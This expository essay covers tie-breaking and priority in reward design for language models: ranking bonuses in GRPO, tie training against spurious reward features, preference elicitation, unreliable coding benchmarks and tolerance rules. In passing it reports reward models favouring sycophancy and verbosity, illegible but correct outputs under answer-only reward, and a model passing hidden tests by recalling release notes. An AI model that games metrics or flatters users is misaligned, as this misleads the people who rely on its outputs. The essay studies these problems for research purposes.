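Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would keep a small bonus small. But Liu and colleagues found that without the division, a model can fail to learn from the smaller reward at all. They trained two models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The smaller model used the right format 76% of the time after training with ordinary GRPO, and never after training without the division.

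Dividing by the standard deviation can give a correct answer a large negative advantage. The lowest-ranked correct answer in the table has an advantage of −1.58, so training would make it much less likely. Niu and colleagues prevent this by clipping the advantages. They raise a correct answer's advantage to −0.001 if it is lower than that, and they lower a wrong answer's advantage to 0.001 if it is higher. With eight distinct ranks and a maximum bonus of 0.1, clipping only changes groups in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong. In mixed groups, every correct answer already has a positive advantage.

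Clipping stops training from directly lowering the probability of a correct but low-ranked answer. That probability can still fall indirectly, because training makes higher-ranked answers more likely and the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1.

### What the results measure

Niu and colleagues trained two models and averaged their scores over eight mathematics benchmarks and two logic benchmarks.

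| Model | Measure | GRPO | RLRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters | Mathematics score | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| | Logic score | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| | Tokens per answer | 6,943 | 6,484 |
| 8B parameters | Mathematics score | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| | Logic score | 54.3 | 64.8 |
| | Tokens per answer | 6,567 | 5,025 |

Before this training, the models scored 52.3 and 61.6 in mathematics. On the smaller model, RLRR therefore raised the score about three times as much as GRPO did, and the answers were shorter.

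Much of the gain, however, seems to depend little on choosing better answers. In one test, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones but randomized the order within each set. The average over four benchmarks was 36.3 with GRPO, 37.5 with the random order and 38.0 with the ranking model. Random ordering thus produced about 70% of the improvement. Clipping may explain this. In an all-correct group, it lets training reinforce some correct answers without penalizing the others, and which ones it reinforces may matter little for accuracy.

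Other tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers stopped sorting by correctness first, the average over six benchmarks fell from 47.1 to 45.7, even though the cap still prevented any wrong answer from getting a higher reward than a correct one. When they stopped sorting by length, accuracy hardly changed (47.2), but answers grew by about 300 tokens. With 16 answers per problem instead of eight, GRPO and RLRR both averaged 55.4, probably because the answers in a larger group are less often all correct or all wrong.

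All these scores measure accuracy, not whether people would prefer the answers that RLRR favours. No person ranked those answers during training. Niu and colleagues trained the ranking model on orderings from the checker, an existing reward model and, where those two conflicted, a stronger language model. They also tried a rank-only reward on writing tasks, which have no correct answer. Scores improved there too, but another model judged the answers. RLRR shows that breaking ties can make training more efficient. Whether the chosen answers are better for readers depends on how well the ranking model reflects what they want.

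### Can one reward put the metric first?

For a single choice among finitely many outputs, as in the kidney example, one reward can rank outputs by the metric first and use preferences only to break ties, provided that the largest possible preference bonus is smaller than the smallest gap between two different metric scores. With 20 tests that gap is 0.05, so a bonus of 0.04 × u(y), with u between 0 and 1, could never put D ahead of B. With a checker that gives only 0 or 1, the gap is 1, and RLRR's bonus of 0.1 is well below that.

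Training, however, favors policies with a higher average reward over many outputs. Suppose one model answers 95% of problems correctly and never receives a bonus, so its average reward is 0.95. Another answers 88% correctly and receives a bonus of 0.1 on each correct answer, so its average reward is 0.88 × 1.1 = 0.968. The less accurate model has the higher average, even though every correct answer still gets a higher reward than every wrong one.

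A model can face this choice because it has to decide how to answer before its answer is checked. Readers may prefer brief solutions, but those solutions may contain slightly more mistakes. If so, writing briefly earns a little more reward on most problems and loses a lot on a few, and the average reward combines these gains and losses.

Gates have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues say that a gate forces a model to maximize the prioritized reward first. That is true for a single answer, but because their length reward is worth as much as correctness, a model that is right half the time and always brief would earn an average of 1, more than a model that is right 95% of the time and always too long. RLRR's bonus is relative, so a model cannot earn the top bonus on every answer, but each update still favours whichever style ranks higher within its group.

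A smaller bonus reduces the problem but does not remove it. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities. Suppose accuracy, p, and average preference, v, can each take any value between 0 and 1, and some function U(p, v) ranks every policy by accuracy first, using preference to break ties. For each p, U(p, 1) must be greater than U(p, 0), which leaves an interval between them. These intervals cannot overlap, because a policy with higher accuracy always ranks higher. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible values of p. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

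Computers can represent only finitely many policies, so the theorem does not strictly apply in practice. But two policies can differ in accuracy by a tiny amount, and a bonus small enough never to outweigh that difference would be too small to be useful.

A developer who can tolerate some loss of accuracy can still use the cap to limit that loss. If wrong answers earn nothing and the bonus on a correct answer is at most c, the policy with the highest average reward has an accuracy of at least p*/(1 + c), where p* is the best accuracy available. With p* = 0.95, a cap of 0.1 guarantees about 86% and a cap of 0.01 guarantees about 94%. The cap therefore works as a tolerance on the metric, much like the threshold in Skalse and colleagues' algorithms. The guarantee applies only if training maximizes the average reward, which GRPO does not do when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group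 where every answer is correct, it responds to a bonus of 0.01 as strongly as to one of 0.1.

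## The case for leaving tied outputs equal

Strict priority and combined rewards both select one output. Other researchers think a model should score outputs equally when they are tied in value. If two hotels are equal in everything a traveller cares about and a model still scores one higher, the difference must come from something that doesn't matter to the traveller, such as the size of the lobby.

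A preference for large lobbies would be harmless if the model used it only when hotels were otherwise equal. But a learned score usually gives lobby size some weight in every comparison, so the model will sometimes recommend a worse hotel because its lobby is larger. Real reward models use similar shortcuts, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among them.

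If the model does not favour any of the tied outputs, the user can choose among them, or the system can pick one at random. Research on this view therefore covers both how to train a model to treat tied outputs equally and how to find out what a particular user wants.

### Training on tied pairs

Tie training, the method that Moya and colleagues propose, adds pairs of equally good responses to the ordinary comparisons. Developers either randomly label one response in each tied pair as the winner or include the pair twice, with each response winning once. The loss function stays the same, whereas some other methods add a separate outcome for ties.

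Let d be the model's preference margin, meaning its score for the first response minus its score for the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair that appears with both labels contributes

L(d) = −log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 1.39, and rises to 2.25 at d = 2. Moving from 0 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.57 on the copy in which the first response wins but raises it by 1.43 on the other copy. A margin of −2 has the same total loss as a margin of 2, so training pushes d towards zero from either side. With random labels, the same happens on average over many pairs.

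Suppose the model scores each hotel with a weighted sum of its features. The margin between two hotels is then the sum of each feature's weight times the difference in that feature. Two tied hotels have the same price, so changing the weight on price cannot change the margin, and training on the pair does not directly change that weight. Their lobbies differ in size, so shrinking the weight on lobby size brings the margin closer to zero.

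Training on one tied pair isn't enough to remove the weights on spurious features, because a positive weight on lobby size could cancel a negative weight on the building's age. If many tied pairs vary in different combinations of these features, every margin can be zero only if the weights on them are zero. Ordinary comparisons are still necessary, since a model trained only on ties would never learn that a lower price is better.

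Outputs with equal reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so a zero margin does not make them equally likely. If the reference model recommends one hotel three times as often as another, a DPO-trained model with a zero margin between them does the same. Training on ties therefore gives programs A, B and C a third each only if the reference model already does.

### What the theorems assume

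Moya and colleagues prove their results for a log-linear model, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Training can change only the weights. They also assume that people's preferences depend only on the relevant features, and that margins stay small enough that a straight line approximates the logistic function.

The simplest case has one spurious feature, whose differences are uncorrelated with differences in the relevant features. Let μ be the average amount by which winners exceed losers on this feature, and let v be the average squared difference. Ordinary comparisons push the feature's weight, θ, in the direction of μ, but the push weakens as the weight grows. Training settles at

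θ = 2μ / (βv)

Now let ordinary comparisons make up a share α of the data and ties the rest, with v_tie the average squared difference within ties. The weight becomes

θ = 2αμ / (β(αv + (1 − α)v_tie))

Ties add nothing to the numerator, because each response wins half the time, but they add to the denominator. If tied pairs vary five times as much as ordinary pairs (v_tie = 5v), making 10% of the data ties cuts the weight to 64% of its original value, and making 30% ties cuts it to 32%. If both kinds of pair vary equally, 10% ties cut it only to 90%. Ties are therefore most useful when their responses differ a lot in spurious features.

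When relevant and spurious features are correlated, the proof also requires that adding ties does not increase the part of the push towards spurious features that remains after the model has accounted for the relevant ones. This condition holds automatically in the simple case above, but Moya and colleagues have to assume it in general.

They also prove that ordinary training "generically" puts some weight on spurious features if winners differ from losers on those features or if the features correlate with relevant ones. More data of the same kind does not remove this weight. *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better* suggests that training puts weight on every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even when every label is right.

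The word "generically" allows for an important exception. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, their scores are a weighted sum of the relevant features, and the model trained on their choices has exact access to those features. With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting weights are then the annotators' own, so lobby size gets a weight of zero even if it closely tracks quality. A spurious feature gets weight when it helps predict the winner beyond what the model can learn from the relevant features. This is probably common, because a language model rarely has an exact measure of quality. In such cases, ignoring the feature may make the model less accurate while the correlation lasts.

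### Results on a small network and a hotel task

Moya and colleagues first tested a small neural network on synthetic data in which a random nonlinear function mixed relevant and spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlations after ordinary training, accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and it stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 comparisons to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% once the set reached 32,000 pairs.

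Tie training reduced the network's reliance on spurious features but did not eliminate it. After ordinary training, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when those features pointed to the better response than when they pointed to the worse one. After tie training, the gap was about 45 points.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose between two synthetic hotels. In the training data, the spurious features had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's value. They tested the model on data that kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

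| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

An informative tie pairs hotels of nearly equal value that differ strongly in their spurious features. Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra data cannot explain the ten-point difference between them in the last column. The exact proportion of ties is unclear. The forum post gives it as 30%, but the paper reports α = 0.3, which by its definition would make ordinary comparisons, not ties, 30% of the data.

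In the last row, the model scored 83% when spurious features were uncorrelated with value and 87% when the correlation was reversed. A model that ignored these features should score about the same in both cases. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, or training may have turned the model's earlier bias toward these features into a slight bias against them.

### Selecting the most useful ties

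If a model is already indifferent between two responses, training on them as a tie changes nothing. The pull towards zero from a two-way pair is proportional to tanh(d/2), so it grows with the size of the margin and then levels off. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to get more out of a limited number of ties:

1. Train a model on the ordinary comparisons alone.
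2. Calculate its margin on every candidate tie.
3. Keep the k ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary comparisons and the selected ties, with a coin flip deciding each tie's label.

A second rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. To first order, it picks the best set of k ties, but it needs gradients and an estimate of how strongly the ordinary comparisons resist each change. The margin rule needs only the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to each response. Moya and colleagues prove that the margin rule is, on average, the best rule that uses only margins if the spurious differences within ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the ordinary data.

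In log-linear simulations, 100 ties chosen by margin worked as well as about 300 chosen at random. With a small neural network and 500 ties, choosing by margin beat choosing at random by about 7.5 points when the correlations were reversed.

For language models, they used a new hotel task and a task with real text. The text task took pairs of safe and unsafe responses and inserted blue diamond emojis into them. In training, the safe response usually had more diamonds, and in the reversed test it usually had fewer. To make a tie, the researchers paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. With 500 ties, the margin rule reached 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis in the reversed tests, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for random selection. The advantage shrank as the selected set approached the full pool. (The hotel scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, since the new task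 has different features and a weaker correlation.)

Accuracy in a reversed test can also rise because a model has learned to penalize the spurious features. To check for this, Moya and colleagues added a test in which those features had no relation to quality. In the log-linear simulations, accuracy on this test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 ties chosen by margin, so the method removed some of the model's reliance on those features.

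Adding the whole pool of ties also lowered accuracy on data like the training data, from 86.0% to 84.2%. The relevant features in these simulations were noisy measures of quality, so the spurious features carried some real information.

The margin rule could be risky outside such experiments. In these experiments, the researchers built each tie by changing only spurious features, so a large margin always meant the model had made a mistake. If the ties came from people judging real responses, a large margin might instead mean that the model had detected a real difference the judges missed, and the rule would put those pairs at the top of the list.

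### Can judges recognize a tie?

Training on ties requires finding them first, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how. Annotators could mark two responses as equally good. Alternatively, a model could rewrite a response in many ways without changing its quality, and annotators could check that the versions are equally good. The ties don't have to be exact, since the hotel experiment used near-ties.

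A biased judge is a harder problem. Suppose a judge unknowingly treats 100 extra words as worth one point of quality. It will then call a tie when one answer is a point worse than another but 100 words longer. Training the model to have a zero margin on such pairs teaches it the same trade-off, so its weight on length settles at the judge's bias instead of zero.

Defenders of leaving ties equal can reply that ordinary comparisons from the same judge contain the same bias, and that the model may add errors by relying on other features that correlate with the judge's choices. Ties that a careful judge identifies can reduce the weight on features that would fool only a hasty judge, but not on features that would fool both.

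Asking a judge to look harder at two nearly equal responses and pick the better one takes more work. The closer the responses are, the less the model learns about quality from the judge's choice, and the more likely that choice is to reflect a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Choosing at random would avoid this bias.

Developers could instead collect pairs in which the better response is also shorter. Each such pair would reduce the weight on length at least as much as a tie would. But developers can collect these pairs only for features they have thought of, and too many would make the model favor shorter responses. Ties reduce the weight on any spurious feature that differs between the two responses, and their effect fades as the weight approaches zero.

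### When only the metric is tied

These replies help only if the pairs are value ties. Developers would be tempted to use metric ties instead, because automatic checkers produce them in huge numbers, while value ties require human judgement or careful construction.

Suppose programs A, B and C all pass 20 tests, but reviewers prefer B because it is easier to read. If developers label the pairs at random and train on them, the model learns to give readability less weight. Tie training acts on whatever differs between two supposedly equal outputs, so the mathematics that shrinks the weight on lobby size also shrinks the weight on readability. It could also remove a model's preference against the mixed-language answers that DeepSeek had to correct with further training.

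Choosing ties by margin would make the damage worse. If a model had already learned to favour readable code, its largest margins would be on the pairs that differ most in readability, so the rule would select those pairs first. So the argument for indifference holds for metric ties only after someone has checked that the remaining differences don't matter.

Differences between tied outputs sometimes matter to some people and not to others. If two programs are tied but only one has comments, a beginner may need the comments, while an expert would be equally happy with either program. No single ranking suits both, but the system can ask each user which output they prefer.

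### Letting the user choose

The system first has to generate alternatives that differ in ways a user might care about. Four programs that differ only in their variable names offer no real choice, and a model with mode collapse may keep producing the same program. The system then asks the user the question whose answer should best separate the alternatives, updates its estimate of what the user wants, and stops when one alternative ranks far enough above the others.

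Suppose a model has four correct programs, one for each combination of comments or no comments and external libraries or none. Before asking anything, it assigns each an equal probability of being the user's favourite. Asking about libraries splits the programs in half, so the answer gives one bit of information. Asking whether the user wants one particular program gives 0.81 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no. Asking whether the program should pass the tests gives no information, because all four pass them.

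After the user truthfully answers questions about libraries and comments, one program remains. If each answer has a 90% chance of reflecting what the user wants, and errors are independent, the leading program has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of being the one the user wants. A system that stops at 80% would return it, and one that requires 95% would ask again. If the user has no preference on either question, the system can pick at random, and some people may prefer a random choice from the start.

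*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to question users about whom a system has no earlier data. It cites a previous evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn a user's preferences led to a response that fitted the user worse than a generic one. The paper's own system, CAPE, asks users about criteria such as tone or level of detail instead of showing them finished outputs.

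CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together from other users' complete profiles, and represents each user by a small set of hidden variables. It usually asks a new user about the criterion whose answer should reveal most about those variables, but on some tasks it asks about the criterion it is least certain of. After each answer, it updates its estimate with Bayes' rule. After five questions, it predicts the user's preferences on every criterion, including those it never asked about, and a separate language model writes the response. In one example, the next question is about formal definitions if the user rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user wants one.

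Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on 100 problems in each of four subjects, with 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE could ask about 15 criteria for each problem, but a typical user cared about only two to four. In the table, a generic response scores 0 and a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
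|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO), five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE did best in every subject, partly because its questions depended on users' earlier answers. When two users answered the same question differently, their next questions from CAPE differed 39% to 62% of the time. With the model trained by reinforcement learning, they differed at most 28% of the time, and in mathematics every user got the same questions.

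Most of the benefit requires no questions. Using the average person's preferences scores 72 to 82, and asking five questions adds only four to six points. Choosing the questions well adds even less. CAPE closed 24% of the gap that remained after using average preferences, compared with 21% when it asked about criteria at random, a difference equivalent to saving one question per user.

These results are evidence against choosing at random among outputs that score equally on a metric. If most users prefer clear explanations, a system that picks randomly among correct answers will often give them a worse answer than a sensible default would. Random choice makes more sense when the available information about people in general and about the particular user gives no reason to favour one output.

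Real users may also be harder to question than the simulated ones, which answered briefly from fixed profiles. A language model judged how well the final responses suited these simulated users. Bose and colleagues note that real people can be inconsistent or change their minds, and that their work does not help users form preferences they haven't yet considered. Showing users two finished programs might help more with that than asking about criteria, because someone can find one program easier to follow without being able to say beforehand what they would find easier. CAPE does not generate such alternatives, and it always asks five questions, even if the first two answers are enough to choose an output.

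## Are outputs with the same score really equal?

Treating programs A, B and C as equal is a mistake if the tests miss a difference that users care about. Giving test scores strict priority over preferences can also be a mistake, if D scored lower than B only because of bad luck or a faulty test. A reward that combines the two can correct either error, but only if the weight on preference roughly matches how unreliable the metric is. Most of the evidence on how often metrics are wrong comes from code.

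### Code that passes its tests

In a large software project, maintainers review each proposed change before they merge it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice checked whether code that passes tests would also pass such a review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, its solution passed all of the task's tests, which the model could not see. METR staff then reviewed 15 solutions by hand and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. The staff estimated that each of the four needed at least 15 more minutes of work, and 26 on average.

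The solutions that failed the tests had problems with documentation, formatting and quality at rates broadly similar to those of the four that passed. Four is too few to establish much, but if the pattern holds, test scores carry little information about these problems, and reviewers' preferences would add information that the scores lack.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check solutions to 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change, or which model.

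The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, they accepted only a third to a half, depending on the model. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

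The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the problem. Only style is plausibly a matter of preference. The tests were supposed to catch changes that break other code, so the reviewers were partly correcting the primary metric.

These rates combine results from many issues, whereas a tie set contains solutions to only one. If the passing solutions to each issue were either all good or all bad, choosing among tied solutions would achieve nothing. That is unlikely, because all five models attempted the same issues and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

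The 68% figure is also a reason to limit the weight given to a single reviewer's preference. On average, the maintainers judged the human-written changes to be about 90% of the way to ready, so many of their rejections probably concerned details that another maintainer would have been more lenient about. METR adds that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the rates may be out of date, but better models won't change what a test suite checks, including whether it checks style.

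### Correct answers that people cannot check

Two solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same correct answer, yet one can be much easier for a reader to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways within one response. Later, its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

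Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but became slower and less accurate on later ones. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a small model, the verifier, to recognize correct solutions. They rewarded the main model for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly and, in a separate role, for wrong solutions that it rated highly. These wrong solutions gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. By the end, contractors could check the main model's solutions about as well as they could before training. The model was much more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

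If accuracy has strict priority, it can't be traded for solutions that are easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this trade-off. The method first trains a solver to be as accurate as possible, then trains a second model to rewrite the solver's solutions so they are easy to check, while keeping the answers the same. Because the answer is fixed, ease of checking is used only to choose between solutions with the same answer and no longer competes with accuracy.

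### Good outputs outside the tie set

A preference that only breaks ties can help when tests are too lenient, because the good output is still among the tied outputs, but not when the tests wrongly reject the good output.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

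One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A solution that does the same job with a differently named function fails on the import, before any test checks its behavior. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

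Knowing such details can also raise a score without making the code better. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Of two equally good solutions, the one whose author had read those notes would have been more likely to pass.

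METR found far fewer wrongly rejected solutions. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are bound to be common among those. If none of the other 362 problems had faulty tests, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. METR's result of one issue in 27 can't rule that out, since its 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%.

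After the audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it also audited later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little that incomplete solutions passed. Human reviewers named low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

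### Small leads are often noise

Even good tests give only an estimate if they are a sample of the cases that users will meet. Suppose that two programs each pass about 90% of 100 independent cases. The standard error of each pass rate, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

and the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042

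or about 4 points. If one program passes 92 cases and the other 90, the lead is less than half a standard error. Two equally good programs would differ by 2 points or more about 70% of the time. A lead would have to be about 8 points to meet the usual 95% standard, and for a 2-point lead to meet it, the developers would need about 1,700 cases.

Running both programs on the same cases usually reduces the error, because both tend to fail the hard cases. If the programs differ on only four of the 100 cases, and one of them passes three of those four, the standard error of its 2-point lead falls to about 2 points. That lead is still too small to show which program is better, but under strict priority it would override any preference.

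Choosing the best of many candidates makes the problem worse. Among ten equally good programs with a true pass rate of 90%, the top scorer will pass about 94 of the 100 cases on average. Sampling more programs therefore raises the expected top score even if none of the new programs is better.

A tie on a small test suite is also weak evidence that programs are equally reliable. A program that fails on 10% of all cases has a 12% chance of passing all 20 randomly chosen tests. Programs A, B and C could therefore differ considerably in reliability, and reviewers who have read the code might know which is the weakest.

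Sampling error matters less when a test checks something that every acceptable program must do. If the test that D failed checks that the program never deletes a user's files, the developers can reject D without a larger sample. If the test was one of many interchangeable inputs, a single failure is weak evidence that B is better. D scores 0.95 in both cases, so the developers have to look at the test it failed.

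### Treating near-ties as ties

A tolerance rule deals with small leads by widening the tie set to include every output y with m(y) ≥ m_best − τ, where m_best is the highest score on the primary metric and τ is the tolerance. It then applies the second criterion, as in the kidney exchange. With τ = 0.05, program D enters the set and wins because the reviewers like it best. The rule ignores preferences for outputs outside the set, but within the set it lets even the smallest preference outweigh any difference on the metric.

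Developers can define the tolerance as a proportion instead of a fixed amount. *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) does this for sorting data into groups, allowing the first objective to fall short of its best value by a set factor. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a traveller who will accept a route up to 20% slower than the fastest. The traveller can set this tolerance without knowing how long the fastest route takes.

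*DARC* applies its tolerance to a cautious value, which estimates how satisfied people will be with a chat response:

V(y) = −(1/β) × log E[exp(−βR)]

where R is a rater's satisfaction, E is the average over raters, and a larger β gives low ratings more influence. With β = 1, a response that everyone rates 7 has a value of 7. A response that half of the raters give 10 and the other half give 5 has a higher average, 7.5, but a value of only about 5.7. Among the responses near the highest value, the rule picks the one whose ratings vary least.

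The researchers tested the tolerance rule on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, and evaluated the chosen responses using ratings they had kept out of the selection. Responses chosen with the tolerance rule received an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.84 for those chosen by cautious value alone and 7.56 for those chosen by highest estimated satisfaction. On the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, the tolerance rule usually tied with choosing by highest estimated satisfaction (11 wins, 80 ties and 9 losses). On the fifth with the most disagreement, it won 51 comparisons and lost 4.

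The average rating rose even though the rule gives up some estimated satisfaction, which suggests that the top-scoring responses scored highest partly because of errors in the estimates. Developers rarely have several human ratings for each response, so the method instead rewords a response several times and measures how much a reward model's score changes. On the test prompts, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, so the method will sometimes pick a response that people disagree about.

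A tolerance can also be a loss that people are willing to accept. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) studies agents that plan a task without knowing that some of their actions bother people. The agent learns a penalty for those actions from human feedback, such as disapproval or corrections. It then plans again to keep the penalty low while losing no more than a set amount of its expected task reward, called the slack.

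In their example, each move across a grid costs an agent 1 at high speed or 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a separate penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near. Suppose the lowest-cost route takes ten moves and crosses three puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian, and there is no good detour. Driving fast all the way costs 10, and slowing down for every puddle costs 13. With a slack of 3, the agent slows down for all three puddles. With a slack of 1, it slows down only for the puddle beside the pedestrian. With no slack, it drives fast through all three.

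Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the least slack that avoids every side effect. The algorithm finds the best plan, removes the actions that cause side effects, finds the best remaining plan, and takes the difference in expected reward between the two plans. If no plan remains, the task is impossible without side effects, and a person has to decide how much slack to allow. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several agents that work together.

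The right size for a tolerance depends on the reason for it. A tolerance for sampling error should shrink as the developers add test cases, and should be larger when they compare more candidates. The slack in the puddle example reflects how much delay people will accept to stay dry. The agent already knows that the penalty for slowing down is 3, so better measurement would not change the slack. A developer who chooses D over B should know whether they did so because D may be as reliable or because its readability is worth an extra failure.

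### When a tolerance makes choices run in a circle

Treating scores within 0.03 of each other as equal is inconsistent, because X can be within 0.03 of Y, and Y within 0.03 of Z, while X and Z are further apart. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) showed that under certain conditions people's choices run in predictable circles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and that a rule ignoring small differences on the first criterion can produce these circles. Few people may choose this way, since Birnbaum (2010) found very few who showed the circular pattern that one such rule predicts, but software that applies the rule will follow it every time.

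Suppose that outputs X, Y and Z score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 on the metric, that people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and that scores within 0.03 of each other count as tied. X then beats Y and Y beats Z on preference, because each pair is tied on the metric. But Z beats X on the metric, because it scores 0.04 higher, so the three results form a cycle.

A system that keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with the next candidate will then choose whichever candidate comes last, so its result depends on the order. If it starts with X and Y, it ends with Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ends with X, and if it starts with X and Z, it ends with Y.

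Measuring the tolerance from the best score in the whole pool removes the cycle, since the rule then returns one answer for any given pool, but the underlying problem remains. Suppose a fourth candidate, W, scores 0.96 and is the one people like least.

| Candidates | Best score | Within 0.03 of the best | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 0.92 | X, Y | X |
| X, Y, Z | 0.94 | Y, Z | Y |
| X, Y, Z, W | 0.96 | Z, W | Z |

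Adding Z moves the choice from X to Y, and adding W moves it from Y to Z. In both cases, the new candidate changes which of the existing candidates is chosen without being chosen itself. In best-of-n sampling, the same user could therefore get a less popular program because the system generated one more candidate and discarded it. If that candidate scored high by luck, noise has determined the choice despite the tolerance.

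The size of the tolerance can matter as much as the preferences do. With only X, Y and Z available, a tolerance of 0.01 selects Z, 0.03 selects Y and 0.05 selects X. Anyone who sets the tolerance after seeing the candidates can therefore pick any of the three, so developers should set it beforehand, based on the sampling error or the loss they will accept. They can then check whether slightly different values would change the choice, in which case the case for the winner is weak.

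Developers should also measure the tolerance from the best score available, not from the output or model they currently use. If a team replaces its model whenever users prefer a new one that scores at most 3 points lower, it could lose 3 points with every release.

None of this arises when the scores fall into well-separated clusters. In the simplest case, a checker gives only 0 or 1, and any tolerance below 1 leaves the set of tied outputs unchanged. With scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, a tolerance of 0.03 treats the first two as tied and clearly excludes the third.

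Where scores are spread more evenly, a fixed standard avoids this problem. If every program that passes at least 90% of the cases is good enough, X, Y, Z and W all qualify, and X wins whether or not W is there. But a fixed standard is useless when no candidate meets it, and someone has to justify the 90%. Rounding scores into bands also gives a consistent order, but the boundaries are arbitrary. With bands 5 points wide, W at 0.96 would beat X at 0.90, Y at 0.92 and Z at 0.94, although it leads Z by only 2 points and nobody likes it.

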